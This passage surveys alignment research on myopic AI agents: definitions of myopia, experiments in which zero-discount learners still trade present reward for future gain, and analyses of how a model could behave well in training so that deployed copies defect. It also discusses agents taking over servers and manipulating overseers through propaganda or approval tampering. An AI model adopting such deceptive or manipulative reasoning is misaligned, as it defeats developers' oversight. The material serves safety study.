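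Under this definition, an agent with ordinary discounting is not myopic, even if its discount rate γ is tiny. For any γ between 0 and 1, the agent values reward 6 at γ times reward 5 in every decision, so all its decisions make the same trade-off. An agent that gives the present reward a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the one after that 1/3, and so on is myopic, because its earlier and later decisions are inconsistent. Offered 10 points now or 15 at the next step, it takes the 10, because the 15 are worth only 7.5 to it. If the same choice lies ten steps ahead, the options are worth 10/11 and 15/12, so it prefers to wait for the 15.

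In May 2020 the forum user Tetraspace worked out what unequal weights do to a learner's total reward. Let x be an adjustable parameter, let r₁ and r₂ be two rewards that depend on it, and let r₁′ and r₂′ be the rates at which they change as x increases. A learner with weights f₁ and f₂ changes x by a small step size ε times f₁r₁′ + f₂r₂′. The unweighted total r₁ + r₂ then changes by approximately

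ε(r₁′ + r₂′)(f₁r₁′ + f₂r₂′).

This is negative whenever the two brackets have opposite signs. Suppose that increasing x by one unit raises the first reward by 1 and lowers the second by 3. A learner that values only the first reward (f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0) will increase x. With ε = 0.1, the first reward rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.3, so the total falls by 0.2. With f₂ = 0.5, the learner decreases x instead, and the total rises by 0.1. The direction changes at f₂ = 1/3, the same threshold as in the two-period table for deceptive alignment, because both examples involve a choice between 1 unit now and 3 later.

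A myopic learner can therefore steadily reduce its own reward by following its training signal. Whether this is a defect depends on the task. For a predictor that could manipulate its data, Demski thought honest predictions were worth the lost reward.

Demski acknowledged that generalized objectives left out directionality. An absolutely myopic predictor won't give a bad answer now to make later questions easier, but it may still choose among self-fulfilling predictions to score well on the current question. Newcomb's problem also poses a difficulty for the definition. Suppose an agent with ordinary discounting faces the problem many times at long intervals, and each predictor knows about as much about the agent as the agent does. The agent may want to take both boxes today but want its later selves to take one, so it disagrees with its later decisions even though its discount weights are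 consistent.

Demski also noticed that the definition works only under some decision theories. If each decision has its own weights, the decisions are like separate players in a game. Players who can bargain, or who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, may reach an arrangement that benefits all of them, and they would then behave like one far-sighted agent. To keep myopic agents distinct from far-sighted ones, he had to exclude decision theories that recommend such cooperation.

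His third, broader definition describes myopia as a refusal to take certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that make something better by the agent's standards and nothing worse. An agent that declines to profit from self-fulfilling predictions is myopic under this definition. Demski was not satisfied with it because it describes only what the agent fails to do, not what it is trying to do.

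Hubinger commented that even absolute myopia would not be enough to prevent deceptive alignment, because it also matters what the objective is about. In Hubinger's view, an agent that cares about the state of the world moves too easily towards full agency, and one that cares about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself. Hubinger wanted an objective that depends only on the agent's output and disregards its consequences. Ofer added that "output" should mean the result as the program formally defines it, since the physical contents of memory are part of the world, as in Dai's example. Demski worried that a goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output by its expected consequences. Hubinger agreed and specified that the objective must not score outputs through their consequences, but this restates the stop-gradient in words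 and leaves open how an overseer would recognize one.

One reader wrote that "Defining Myopia" had left them more confused about the word and asked for a short definition. Demski replied in July 2020 that any definition, including those in the post, was likely to be too hasty. He had been using "myopia" to focus attention on a group of related examples, and had introduced "partial agency" partly so that readers wouldn't assume he meant something better defined. The later encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, by Dakara, abramdemski and others, is similarly broad and treats concern for immediate rewards alone as the most extreme case. In 2021, *Open Problems with Myopia* reserved the word for myopic cognition, not myopic training.

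## 2019 to 2020: whether myopic training produces myopic models

Demski argued that a model gains no lasting advantage from making its future data easier to predict if its rivals can exploit the easier data too. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested standard learning algorithms in the case where each learner keeps the benefit of its own influence. They found that a learner with a discount rate of zero can still learn to give up reward now for more later. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had presented an early version of this result at a 2019 workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

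Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learner causes in its own future inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes a driver brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. But a news site's recommendation system, which is supposed to predict clicks, can also improve its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The researchers call an incentive to improve the score this way "hidden" if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would.

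### A game against one's own last move

In a complicated environment, a learner may leave an incentive alone only because exploiting it is too difficult. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly exploit any incentive that is revealed to it. In one of them, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At every time step it either cooperates or defects, and gets one of these rewards:

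| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 1/2 at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next. The agent observes nothing, not even its last move, so its policy is a single probability p of cooperating. Its average reward is (p − 1)/2, which is highest when it always cooperates.

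A learner that gives the next reward a weight of γ should cooperate only if γ is greater than 1/2. At γ = 0 it should defect, so it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperation counts as failure because here it means giving up reward now to improve one's future inputs, which the designers set γ to zero to prevent.

A second unit test covers supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error, so predicting 0 for each minimizes its expected loss at the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step, with no randomness. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current step's expected squared error.

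### What an outer loop changes

Ordinary algorithms, namely plain gradient descent in the supervised test and REINFORCE with γ = 0 in the game, passed by almost never giving up present performance for later gains.

Krueger and colleagues got different results when they added an outer loop, a second learning process that adjusts the first. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the weakest 20% with copies of the strongest 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners still had γ = 0, and the outer loop ranked them only by their result on the last step of each interval. Even so, learners in large populations often failed both tests when the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner, and short intervals let the outer loop copy it more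 often.

An outer loop that adds up rewards over many steps would favor cooperation. But the agents failed even when the interval was one step long, so that the outer loop compared only current rewards. An example with five agents, adapted from the paper, shows how this can happen. All five are cooperating and getting 0 when one switches to defecting. It gets 1/2, the highest score, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. The copy takes over an environment in which the last move was cooperation, so it also gets 1/2, but the original defector now gets −1/2 because its own last move was defection. One step later both defectors get −1/2, while the three cooperators get 0, and copies of the cooperators begin to replace the defectors. A new cooperator in a defector's old environment gets −1 at first, but the outer loop can only replace it with another cooperator, and a step later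 it gets 0, so defection dies out.

This works because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago and is collecting the benefit. Krueger and colleagues suspected that population-based training was both exploiting this correlation and optimizing over a longer period, and they ran a control experiment for each. To test the second effect, they used REINFORCE as the outer loop and gave it the total reward over the interval. Non-myopic behavior appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

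To study the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. With γ = 0, the estimate is the average reward that the action has brought so far. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be either one, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that usually repeats its moves collects a biased sample. Suppose that, for either move, the previous move was the same with probability q. Defecting then averages 1/2 − q and cooperating averages q − 1, so cooperating has the higher estimate when q is above 3/4.

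In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time, often in 80 to 90% of steps. When it tried defecting after a series of cooperative moves, it got 1/2, which raised its estimate for defecting until it switched. Repeated defection then brought −1/2 each time, and the agent switched back. The pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but it appeared only when the agent started with an artificial memory of defecting for −1/2 and began as if it had just cooperated. Without those starting conditions, every agent learned to defect. The correlation alone can therefore be enough to produce cooperation, but the experiment doesn't show that this is common.

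Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Like evidential decision theory, Q-learning here favors the action that correlates with a good past, although the action can't change that past.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then tried population-based training on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommendation system puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and their interest in its topic always grows. The recommendation system was a small network that learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate of 20 such networks with a copy of the most accurate.

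Over 20 trials, the outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also shifted faster, and interests shifted further in total. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Networks under the outer loop caused less shift than ordinary ones below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that a network has to be fairly good at the task before it can exploit its influence.

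The simulation can't show that real recommendation systems do this, because its rules guarantee that recommendations change users. Krueger and colleagues called it an extremely crude picture of reality. The comparison is still informative because both groups of networks had the same task and the same measure of success, and adding an outer loop was enough to increase the shift.

### Context swapping and its limits

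The proposed remedy, context swapping, has N learners share N copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If N is larger than the interval of the outer loop, no learner returns to a copy before the learners are next compared. A learner that cooperates then lowers its own reward, while the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy and improves that learner's ranking. Context swapping deliberately creates the sharing that Demski's argument relied on.

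Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment during training, reduced non-myopic behavior to nearly the level of the ordinary algorithms in both unit tests, and no Q-learning agent still cooperated most of the time. With only ten learners and swaps at every step, though, agents still cooperated in up to 20% of steps. The method failed on the simulated news site. It had no significant effect on how far or how fast the users changed under population-based training, and without that outer loop it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the site start with the same users, but those users change differently in each copy, so each swap moves a network to users who need different predictions. A real company would also have only one user base, with no interchangeable copies to swap between.

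### What a discount rate of zero leaves open

Setting the discount factor γ to zero removes later rewards from a learner's objective, but the unit tests show that the learner may still not behave myopically. Its behavior also depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action and on any outer loop that selects among learners. Developers run such a loop when they train several models and keep the best one.

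Hubinger later listed several conflicting meanings of "myopic training". One was simply γ = 0, and another added the requirement that training reward causal reasoning in the limit, so that an agent doesn't cooperate with its past self in a prisoner's dilemma. Rohin Shah thought that the requirement follows from γ = 0 if the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning hold, including independent episodes. The unit tests break those assumptions on purpose, by letting one round affect the next. (A 2021 thought experiment about an agent with a button uses the same device.)

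The tests concern only behavior. The agent in the game consists of one or two adjustable numbers, so it does no reasoning that could be myopic or far-sighted. The argument about reasoning came from other work.

### Approval and summed reward

In 2020 the alignment researcher Richard Ngo published arguments against relying on myopic training for safety. He defined a myopic learner as one trained with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0), so each action is reinforced only by its immediate reward. To train such a learner for long-term work, the reward for each action must therefore include a judgment of how much the action will help later. Ngo called this judgment an approval function, M(s, a), where a is the action and s is the situation. Imitation also counts as training on approval, with approval measuring how closely the agent matches the person it imitates.

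Ngo first pointed out how difficult this makes the overseer's job. A simple program can check who has won a game of Go, and DeepMind's AlphaGo could learn from the results which of its moves had been good. Ngo estimated that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if the overseer had needed to understand the merits of each move in advance. Similarly, a speech is easier to judge once the audience has reacted than from the draft.

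This drawback might be acceptable if it made the agent safer, but Ngo argued that myopic training makes no inherent difference to safety. Suppose an agent has two steps to do a job. At the first, it can either start work or take over extra servers.

| First action | Reward now | Best reward at the second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Take over servers | 0 | 10 | 10 |

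An agent trained on summed reward learns to take over the servers. An agent trained only on the immediate rewards in the second column starts work instead, but that kind of training is useless for any job whose results come later. The overseer therefore approves each action according to its likely long-term value. If the overseer predicts perfectly and uses the same standard as the rewards, starting work gets an approval of 5 and taking over the servers gets 10. The agent then takes over the servers again, even though it was trained to maximize only the approval for its next action, because that approval already includes the long-term value.

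In the language of reinforcement learning, these approvals are the optimal Q-function of the rewards, meaning the total that each action leads to if the agent does its best afterwards. Ngo noted that one can also go the other way and turn any approval function into a reward function,

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the situation that follows. In the example, with γ = 1, starting work gets 5 − 3 = 2 and taking over the servers gets 10 − 10 = 0, which are the original rewards. For any training on approval there is thus a form of training on summed reward that favors the same actions. (One commenter noted that the reward must be allowed to depend on the action itself, and not just on the outcome.)

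A training horizon of one step doesn't stop a model from learning goal-directed planning. If approval depends on where an action leads, a model that plans many steps ahead can use its plans to work out which action will get the most approval. It then scores well for the same reasons as a planner trained on summed reward. Ngo also expected that if anyone managed to define myopic thinking precisely, other kinds of training could produce it at least as well as myopic training.

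### Tampering and manipulation

The equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its own training. If it can raise its feedback at certain steps, training on summed reward will teach it to seek out those steps, and myopic training generally won't. Ngo granted this but thought it would rarely matter. He argued that, with even basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to discover by chance how to alter its training code, so any agent that did alter it must already have intended to. Designers would have to keep that intention from arising, and he didn't expect myopic training to help much with that. He described this part of the argument as very speculative.

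Manipulating a person is easier to learn by accident, since an agent can do it a little at a time and get slightly more reward each time. Ngo's example is a model that has to write a bestselling novel but may submit only one paragraph at a time, so that no single output is long enough to manipulate anyone. The model plans a novel that contains propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted text includes the propaganda. The propaganda sways the overseer, who gives the paragraph a higher score, so training reinforces the model's plan to manipulate the overseer.

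Ngo thought the overseer was unlikely to avoid this by predicting less precisely. An overseer who trains a model to build a rocket has to foresee months ahead which bolts the rocket will need, and anyone who can predict in that detail can probably also predict a persuasive text well enough to be persuaded by it. Predictions too vague to persuade the overseer would probably also be too vague to train a competitive agent.

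### The replies

Shah accepted the equivalence and agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. He defended approval because small mistakes in it are less dangerous. In the example, designers who train on summed reward may forget to forbid taking over servers, and the agent then discovers on its own that doing so leads to a reward of 10. An overseer who gives approval can object when the agent tries to take the servers, for example with a score of −5, without knowing what would have followed. Shah also cited a real program for a boat-racing game that learned to go around in circles for points. He argued that a person approving each action would never have approved of the circling.

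Ngo replied that a reward function can penalize anything an overseer can notice. His formula turns the score of −5 into a reward of −5 − 10 = −15, so an agent trained on summed reward will also leave the servers alone. He and Shah still disagreed about whether people are better at judging actions than outcomes. Shah thought they often are, because people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb and only sometimes calculate consequences. Ngo thought that judging actions would fail on tasks that require new strategies, where nobody can tell how good an action is without predicting its results.

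Shah's answer was to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for instance through amplification or through debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge. The agent could then surpass humans without surpassing its overseer. He conceded that if an agent does become more capable than its overseer, myopic training should not be expected to do much better than ordinary training. (Researchers later tested approval training on language models.)

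They also discussed letting the overseer watch a whole series of actions before approving each one. This makes the overseer's job much easier, but Ngo pointed out that it also brings back the incentive to manipulate. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into overrating the final result, the overseer will approve every action in the series. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over N actions shouldn't wait for N actions before judging.

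Alex Turner objected that the equivalence argument applies even to approvals drawn at random. The formula turns those into a reward function too, yet nobody would expect the resulting agent to seek power. He argued that an agent trained on approval would become dangerous only if many separate judgments added up to a dangerous policy. Ngo answered that the judgments aren't separate, because a competitive agent needs an overseer who judges every action by its contribution to the same outcome. Turner then realized that he had been talking about myopic cognition and Ngo about myopic training.

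Hubinger argued that the manipulation argument does not apply to imitation. A model that imitates HCH is scored only on how closely its answer matches HCH's, not on anyone's prediction of the answer's consequences, so propaganda would score well only if HCH would have written it. The model could still be useful over the long term, because HCH may consider the long term when it answers. Ngo called this a reasonable point but didn't expect such imitation to compete with other methods.

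Demski was not sure that calling this training myopic meant very much. If the target of the imitation is itself a far-sighted learner, imitating it myopically is not significantly different from training a far-sighted learner directly. Demski wanted a definition under which small errors in the training signal cannot cause huge errors in the outcome. Imitating HCH might meet that definition if the errors in different answers were independent, but not if one mistake about human values spread through all the consultations that depend on it.

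Hubinger agreed that the two training setups could be equivalent but argued that the resulting models can differ internally. A model that imitates a strange learner will copy quirks that a model pursuing reward directly won't. A far-sighted model would also have an incentive to oversimplify its answers, as in Hubinger's earlier example of blank answers. Hubinger therefore cared much more about myopic cognition than about myopic training, and found it plausible that non-myopic training could produce a myopic model.

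One commenter asked what feature of myopic training would favor a model that tries to match HCH's present answer over one that has adopted HCH's goals and pursues them. If both models give the same answers, their scores can't be used to tell them apart, as in the nine-square grid. Hubinger still considered myopic training necessary for imitating HCH, but by the end of the discussion he, Ngo, Shah and Demski all accepted that it does not guarantee myopic cognition.

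## March 2021: how a myopic agent can still act for the long term

In March 2021, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger argued in *Open Problems with Myopia* that even a model whose reasoning is myopic may hold back now in a way that benefits it later. They called an agent with a discount rate of zero "time-limited myopic", and they distinguished reward, the number that training gives the agent, from utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximize. In most of their examples the agent tries to maximize reward, so the two are equal.

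In the main example, an agent chooses in each episode whether to press a button. Pressing adds 1 to its reward in that episode and subtracts 10 from its reward in the next. Refraining stands for deception, because a deceptive model also gives up reward now for more reward later. The designers therefore want an agent that always presses. Like the unit test by Krueger and colleagues, the example deliberately lets one episode affect the next, to expose far-sighted behavior that would otherwise stay hidden.

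### Deals between similar agents

An agent's reward depends on its own choice and on its predecessor's:

| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | +1 | −9 |
| Agent refrains | 0 | −10 |

A causal agent can't change what its predecessor did, so it compares the two numbers in one column, finds that pressing is better by 1, and presses. If every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9, whereas they would all get 0 if none of them pressed.

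The agents would therefore gain from a deal in which each refrains provided that its predecessor did. They can't negotiate, but Xu and Hubinger argued that they may not need to. The agents reason in similar ways and know it, so an agent that refrains can be fairly confident that its predecessor refrained too. This is superrationality, which means choosing as if one's choice settles what similar reasoners choose. A superrational agent refrains even though it gives no weight to its successor's reward. (The post has "press" at this point, a slip that contradicts its own argument.)

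The agents don't have to be very similar. Let q be the probability that the predecessor made the same choice as the agent. For an agent that reasons evidentially, pressing is worth 1 − 10q and refraining is worth −10(1 − q), so refraining is better whenever q is above 0.55. In the unit test, where the later loss was only twice the immediate gain, the threshold was 3/4. The threshold falls towards 1/2 as the later loss grows relative to the immediate gain.

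Acausal trade is the general name for such arrangements. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) defined it as a deal between two agents that can't interact causally. As LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* explains, neither side can rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, so each cooperates only because it knows the other can somehow predict its behavior. One agent may also live in the other's future. The button agents are in a similar position, except that the agent who benefits from each act of restraint is not the one who repays it.

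The arrangement is fragile if the agents know their place in the series. The first agent has no predecessor, so it has nothing to lose by pressing. The second can work this out, so it can no longer infer the first agent's choice from its own, and it presses too. The same reasoning applies to the third. Superrational restraint is therefore more plausible among agents that don't know how many came before them.

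The parallel with deceptive alignment is also loose. In the button example, a predecessor's restraint directly raises the present agent's reward, whereas in training, a predecessor's good behavior only protects the model's objective from being changed. If the agent in the nine-square grid cares only about reaching corner B in the current run, it gains nothing from its predecessors' restraint when it reciprocates by going to corner A. The model must instead value something that restraint does provide. Xu and Hubinger suggested existence, since a model that fails to deceive might undergo a large update. They also suggested deployment, which is improbable but might be worth a great deal to the model.

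### Not knowing which agent one is

Anthropic uncertainty, an agent's uncertainty about which moment, copy or simulation it is, can produce restraint more directly. Suppose that pressing the button now gives the agent 1 but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, including the one that presses if it is past that step. If p is the agent's probability that it is past step 1,000, its expected reward from pressing is 1 − 10p. The agent presses at p = 0.05, where it expects to gain 0.5, but refrains at p = 0.2, where it expects to lose 1. It refrains whenever p is above 10%, even though it considers only its own present reward.

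Xu and Hubinger gave a second example with two myopic players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma. There is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that each gets the reward for what the other tried to do. Each player's expected reward is then the average of the two original ones:

| Intended actions | Rewards without swapping (Alice, Bob) | Average with a 50% chance of swapping |
|---|---|---|
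| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Without swapping, Alice never does worse by defecting, and she does better if Bob cooperates. With a 50% chance of a swap, she does better by cooperating whatever Bob intends, since she gets 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects. If the chance of a swap is s, defecting against a cooperator is worth 2 − 3s and cooperating is worth 1, so cooperating is the better choice whenever s is above 1/3.

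Xu and Hubinger compared this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Selfish people may choose generous rules because they might be the ones who need them.

For deceptive alignment, the relevant uncertainty is whether the model is in training or deployment. Suppose that good behavior in training loses the model 1 point, and that a deployed copy gets 10 points if the training copies behaved well. If the model assigns a 20% probability to being the deployed copy, a rule of behaving well in training has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Besides being uncertain, the model must treat its choice of rule as one that its earlier copies also made, because a deployed copy's own restraint comes too late to get it deployed. It must also choose the rule before looking for clues about whether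 it is in training. If it looks first and finds that it is, the 10 points no longer count and only the 1-point loss remains.

### Simulations

An agent can also be unsure whether its world is real. Suppose it assigns probability s to being in a simulation whose operators give a reward of R for refraining and nothing for pressing. The expected reward is then 1 − s for pressing and sR for refraining, so the agent refrains if s is above 1/(1 + R). With R = 99, it refrains if s is above 1%. The agent still maximizes only its present reward, but operators with long-term plans can get it to serve those plans by rewarding it immediately.

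Xu had described an extreme version of this problem in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which develops an argument by Christiano. The Solomonoff prior, the starting point of Solomonoff induction, gives every program a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, regardless of how long either takes to run.

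Suppose someone uses this prior to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and their surroundings. Another might simulate the universe from its beginning and then locate the person, which could take less code because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth's current one. A third might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Those inhabitants could predict the person accurately for a long time, gaining influence over the prior's predictions, and then change a prediction when somebody relies on it for an important decision.

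Based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow very simple rules, Xu estimated that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to specify a universe that gives rise to such beings. A program that fits all the evidence surrounding an important decision would need at least about a million bytes. The beings could also devote far more of their predictive power to the few cases they care about by ignoring the rest. Xu guessed that only one universe in a million to a billion would use a version of the prior that suited them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand would be important.

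One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then starts to manipulate must be longer than one that is always honest. Xu replied that the simulated beings decide to switch by reasoning about their situation, as a deceptive learned optimizer does, so the switch adds no length to the program. Another objection is that beings with opposing aims would cancel each other out. Xu thought that one especially simple universe might dominate, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length. Xu conceded that it is an empirical question whether such beings would have the resources to simulate other universes in enough detail.

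These figures are guesses, and nobody can run the full Solomonoff prior. A neural network has limited computation for each answer and can't simulate a universe to produce it. But the concern may not depend on that prior. David Matolcsi argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the part about Solomonoff induction adds little and that a more general argument can replace it. Cole Wyeth, who had been skeptical, took the original argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer, and Wyeth thought this mistake might leave it open to attack. He still had many reservations about the argument.

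A myopic agent is vulnerable if it takes seriously the possibility that it is being simulated and its objective includes the reward that a simulator would give it, even if it doesn't use Solomonoff induction.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that knows exactly where it is may still hold back if it is updateless. Wei Dai illustrated updateless decision theory with a coin toss that Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009 as "counterfactual mugging". An updateless agent pays after seeing heads because, before the toss, a rule of paying was worth more than a rule of refusing.

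Xu and Hubinger built a version with two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the current agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the previous episode's agent +10 and the current agent -1. The current agent might press DEFERENCE, even though STOP seems better for an agent that knows it exists. Its predecessor gains 10 points if the agent defers, and may have simulated the agent to decide whether to let it exist. The agent might therefore defer either because it could be the simulation or because only agents that defer get to exist.

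On the rewards alone, deferring leaves the agent worse off. If the predecessor's check is reliable, an agent that defers exists and gets −1, while one that would stop never exists and gets 0. Deferring makes sense only if the agent values existing at more than 1 point or expects its own successor to defer. If every agent defers to its predecessor, an agent with a successor loses 1 point and receives 10, for a total of 9.

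Xu and Hubinger thought that the need for a simulation might make such cases unlikely, but the predecessor could also reason about what its successor will do without simulating it. In the case of deception, a deployed model might reason about whether it would exist if it didn't defer to earlier versions of itself, and then partly pursue their values, especially if that requires little sacrifice. The parallel with ordinary training is weak, because gradient descent updates the model on its scores and no earlier version decides which successor to create.

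The coin toss is a closer parallel, with heads standing for training and tails for deployment. A model that chooses its rule before knowing which it is in may decide to behave well in training, and then follow that rule even after it learns that it is in training. The model then doesn't need to stay ignorant of its situation, but only if it reasons in an updateless way and values what its deployed copies would get.

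### Myopic pursuit of the wrong goal

All these agents pursue reward, but an agent can be myopic about any goal. If its only goal is to leave the button alone, it will do so in every episode without considering the future or any other agent.

More generally, a perfectly myopic agent can produce any sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃, …, including those of a model that behaves well until deployment and then turns on its developers. If the agent's utility at step n is 1 when it takes action aₙ and 0 otherwise, it produces the whole sequence by maximizing its utility at each step. Knowing that a model is myopic is therefore never enough to show that it is safe.

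This utility function is a list of instructions, and training is unlikely to produce it. Xu and Hubinger also considered a more natural goal, doing well at gradient descent. A model with this goal could score well in training and be both myopic and unsafe. They didn't expect training to produce this goal either, because it seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, and they saw no path to it along which every small change would improve the model's performance. Their conclusion depends on a judgment about how training works, and an overseer would still have to check a model's goal as well as how far ahead it looks.

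Myopia also doesn't make a model competent. A model trying to imitate people might see someone buy paperclips, infer that people like to acquire them, and convert the universe into paperclips. Xu and Hubinger's example of a myopic agent was originally a model that maximizes approval, which they explained by saying that a human would approve only safe actions. Commenters disputed that claim, and one doubted that it holds against a superhuman optimizer. The example then became a model that imitates people.

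### Decoupling approval from the action

An agent that seeks approval has a reason to tamper with the approval itself, for instance by altering its overseer's brain chemistry, even if it looks no further than the current step. The overseer would disapprove of this beforehand, so Xu and Hubinger considered "decoupling" the approval from the action, which means that the overseer judges an action from a state of mind the action hasn't affected. They cited a proposal by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues in which the overseer gives feedback on queries about actions.

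Perfect decoupling is impossible because an overseer has to learn about an action to judge it, and anything they learn changes their state of mind. In practice, designers can only present the information in a less coercive form or withhold some of it. Withholding information makes the overseer worse at predicting what the action will lead to, as with Ngo's propaganda novel. If the overseer rejects whatever they can't evaluate, the agent can take only actions whose immediate benefits are easy to explain.

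Another proposal, by Carey and colleagues, is to have the agent optimize a model of the overseer instead of the overseer's actual reactions. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the real person, but someone still has to train the model of the overseer. Both methods address influence on the person giving approval, but two copies of an agent could still cooperate because they reason alike. Xu and Hubinger therefore also looked for a way to change the agent's reasoning.

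### A deliberately dumb decision theory

Xu and Hubinger traced most of these problems to an agent that is "too smart", and proposed looking for a "dumb decision theory" that would leave out the troublesome reasoning. They listed five properties it should have and checked causal decision theory against them:

| Desired property | Does causal decision theory have it? |
|---|---|
| Defects against copies of itself and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Yes |
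| Tries to cheat on acausal deals and can't commit itself in advance | Yes |
| Never reasons about anthropic uncertainty | Possibly |
| Never accepts a counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| Never turns itself into an agent without these properties, or creates one | No |

They illustrated the fourth property with a card game. An agent gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it. An opponent who knows the agent's strategy then states a probability p that the card is high, and the agent loses p² dollars. If the agent always shows low cards, it loses nothing with a low card and $1 with a high one, an average of 50 cents. If it never shows a card, the opponent states 0.5 and the agent loses only 25 cents. A dumb agent that holds a low card shows it anyway, because that is best for the hand it has.

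Causal decision theory fails on the last property because a causal agent can expect to do better by adopting a different decision theory. Suppose the agent knows that a 99% reliable predictor will examine it tomorrow for Newcomb's problem. If today it turns itself into an agent that takes one box, it raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. Causal decision theory recommends this change because it would cause the prediction. An agent that cares only about today has no reason to make the change. It might still build a helper that reasons differently if the helper is useful today, which is the problem Hubinger had called forwarding the guarantee.

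The "yes" for acausal deals also has an exception. Armstrong had considered two oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, where one reasons causally and the other uses functional decision theory and knows the first one's code. The functional oracle can commit itself to a dangerous message that will reward the causal oracle for sending one too, which makes joining in the causal oracle's best option. Armstrong's remedy was an oracle that first assumes it will give a fixed default answer, works out how everyone else would respond, and then chooses its own best answer as if the choice couldn't change those responses. This oracle rejects the deal, but it would want its successor to reason differently, so it fails on the last property as well. Armstrong also warned that even an agent that reasons causally may choose as if for all its copies when it doesn't know which copy it is.

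Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, objected to Xu and Hubinger's wording of the third property, that agents should "always think they know who they are". An agent can be certain of where it is and still believe it is in a simulation. Designers would have to instill a much more specific belief, such as that humans created the agent and that no outside intelligence had created or arranged those humans. Kokotajlo didn't think anyone could shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and expected making agents reliably dumb in this sense to be about as hard as aligning them.

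Xu and Hubinger also cited a design by Cohen and colleagues in which the agent plans with only the most probable model of the world. Kokotajlo pointed out that this helps only if simulation is unlikely. If the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation, it will plan with the wrong model. Someone in the thread agreed that the design didn't help much, and suggested that a dumb agent needn't be dumb by its own standards, since it could look at agents that trade acausally and think they were giving up utility for nothing. But the same person conceded that updateless agents would get more utility in the decision problems agents actually encounter.

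Researchers can now test part of this on language models. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, the major models favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem, possibly because human raters reward answers that sound thoughtful and cooperative. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 experiment, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. Models might not act on their stated opinions, but these answers show that capable models don't adopt a dumb decision theory by default.

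The Kimi experiment also tested whether training can change this. The researchers had Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both players cooperated, each got 1, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it, according to how far they were from it. If 8 answers cooperate and 8 defect, a cooperator averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15, or about −0.07, and a defector averages (8 × 2)/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though each answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all defected.

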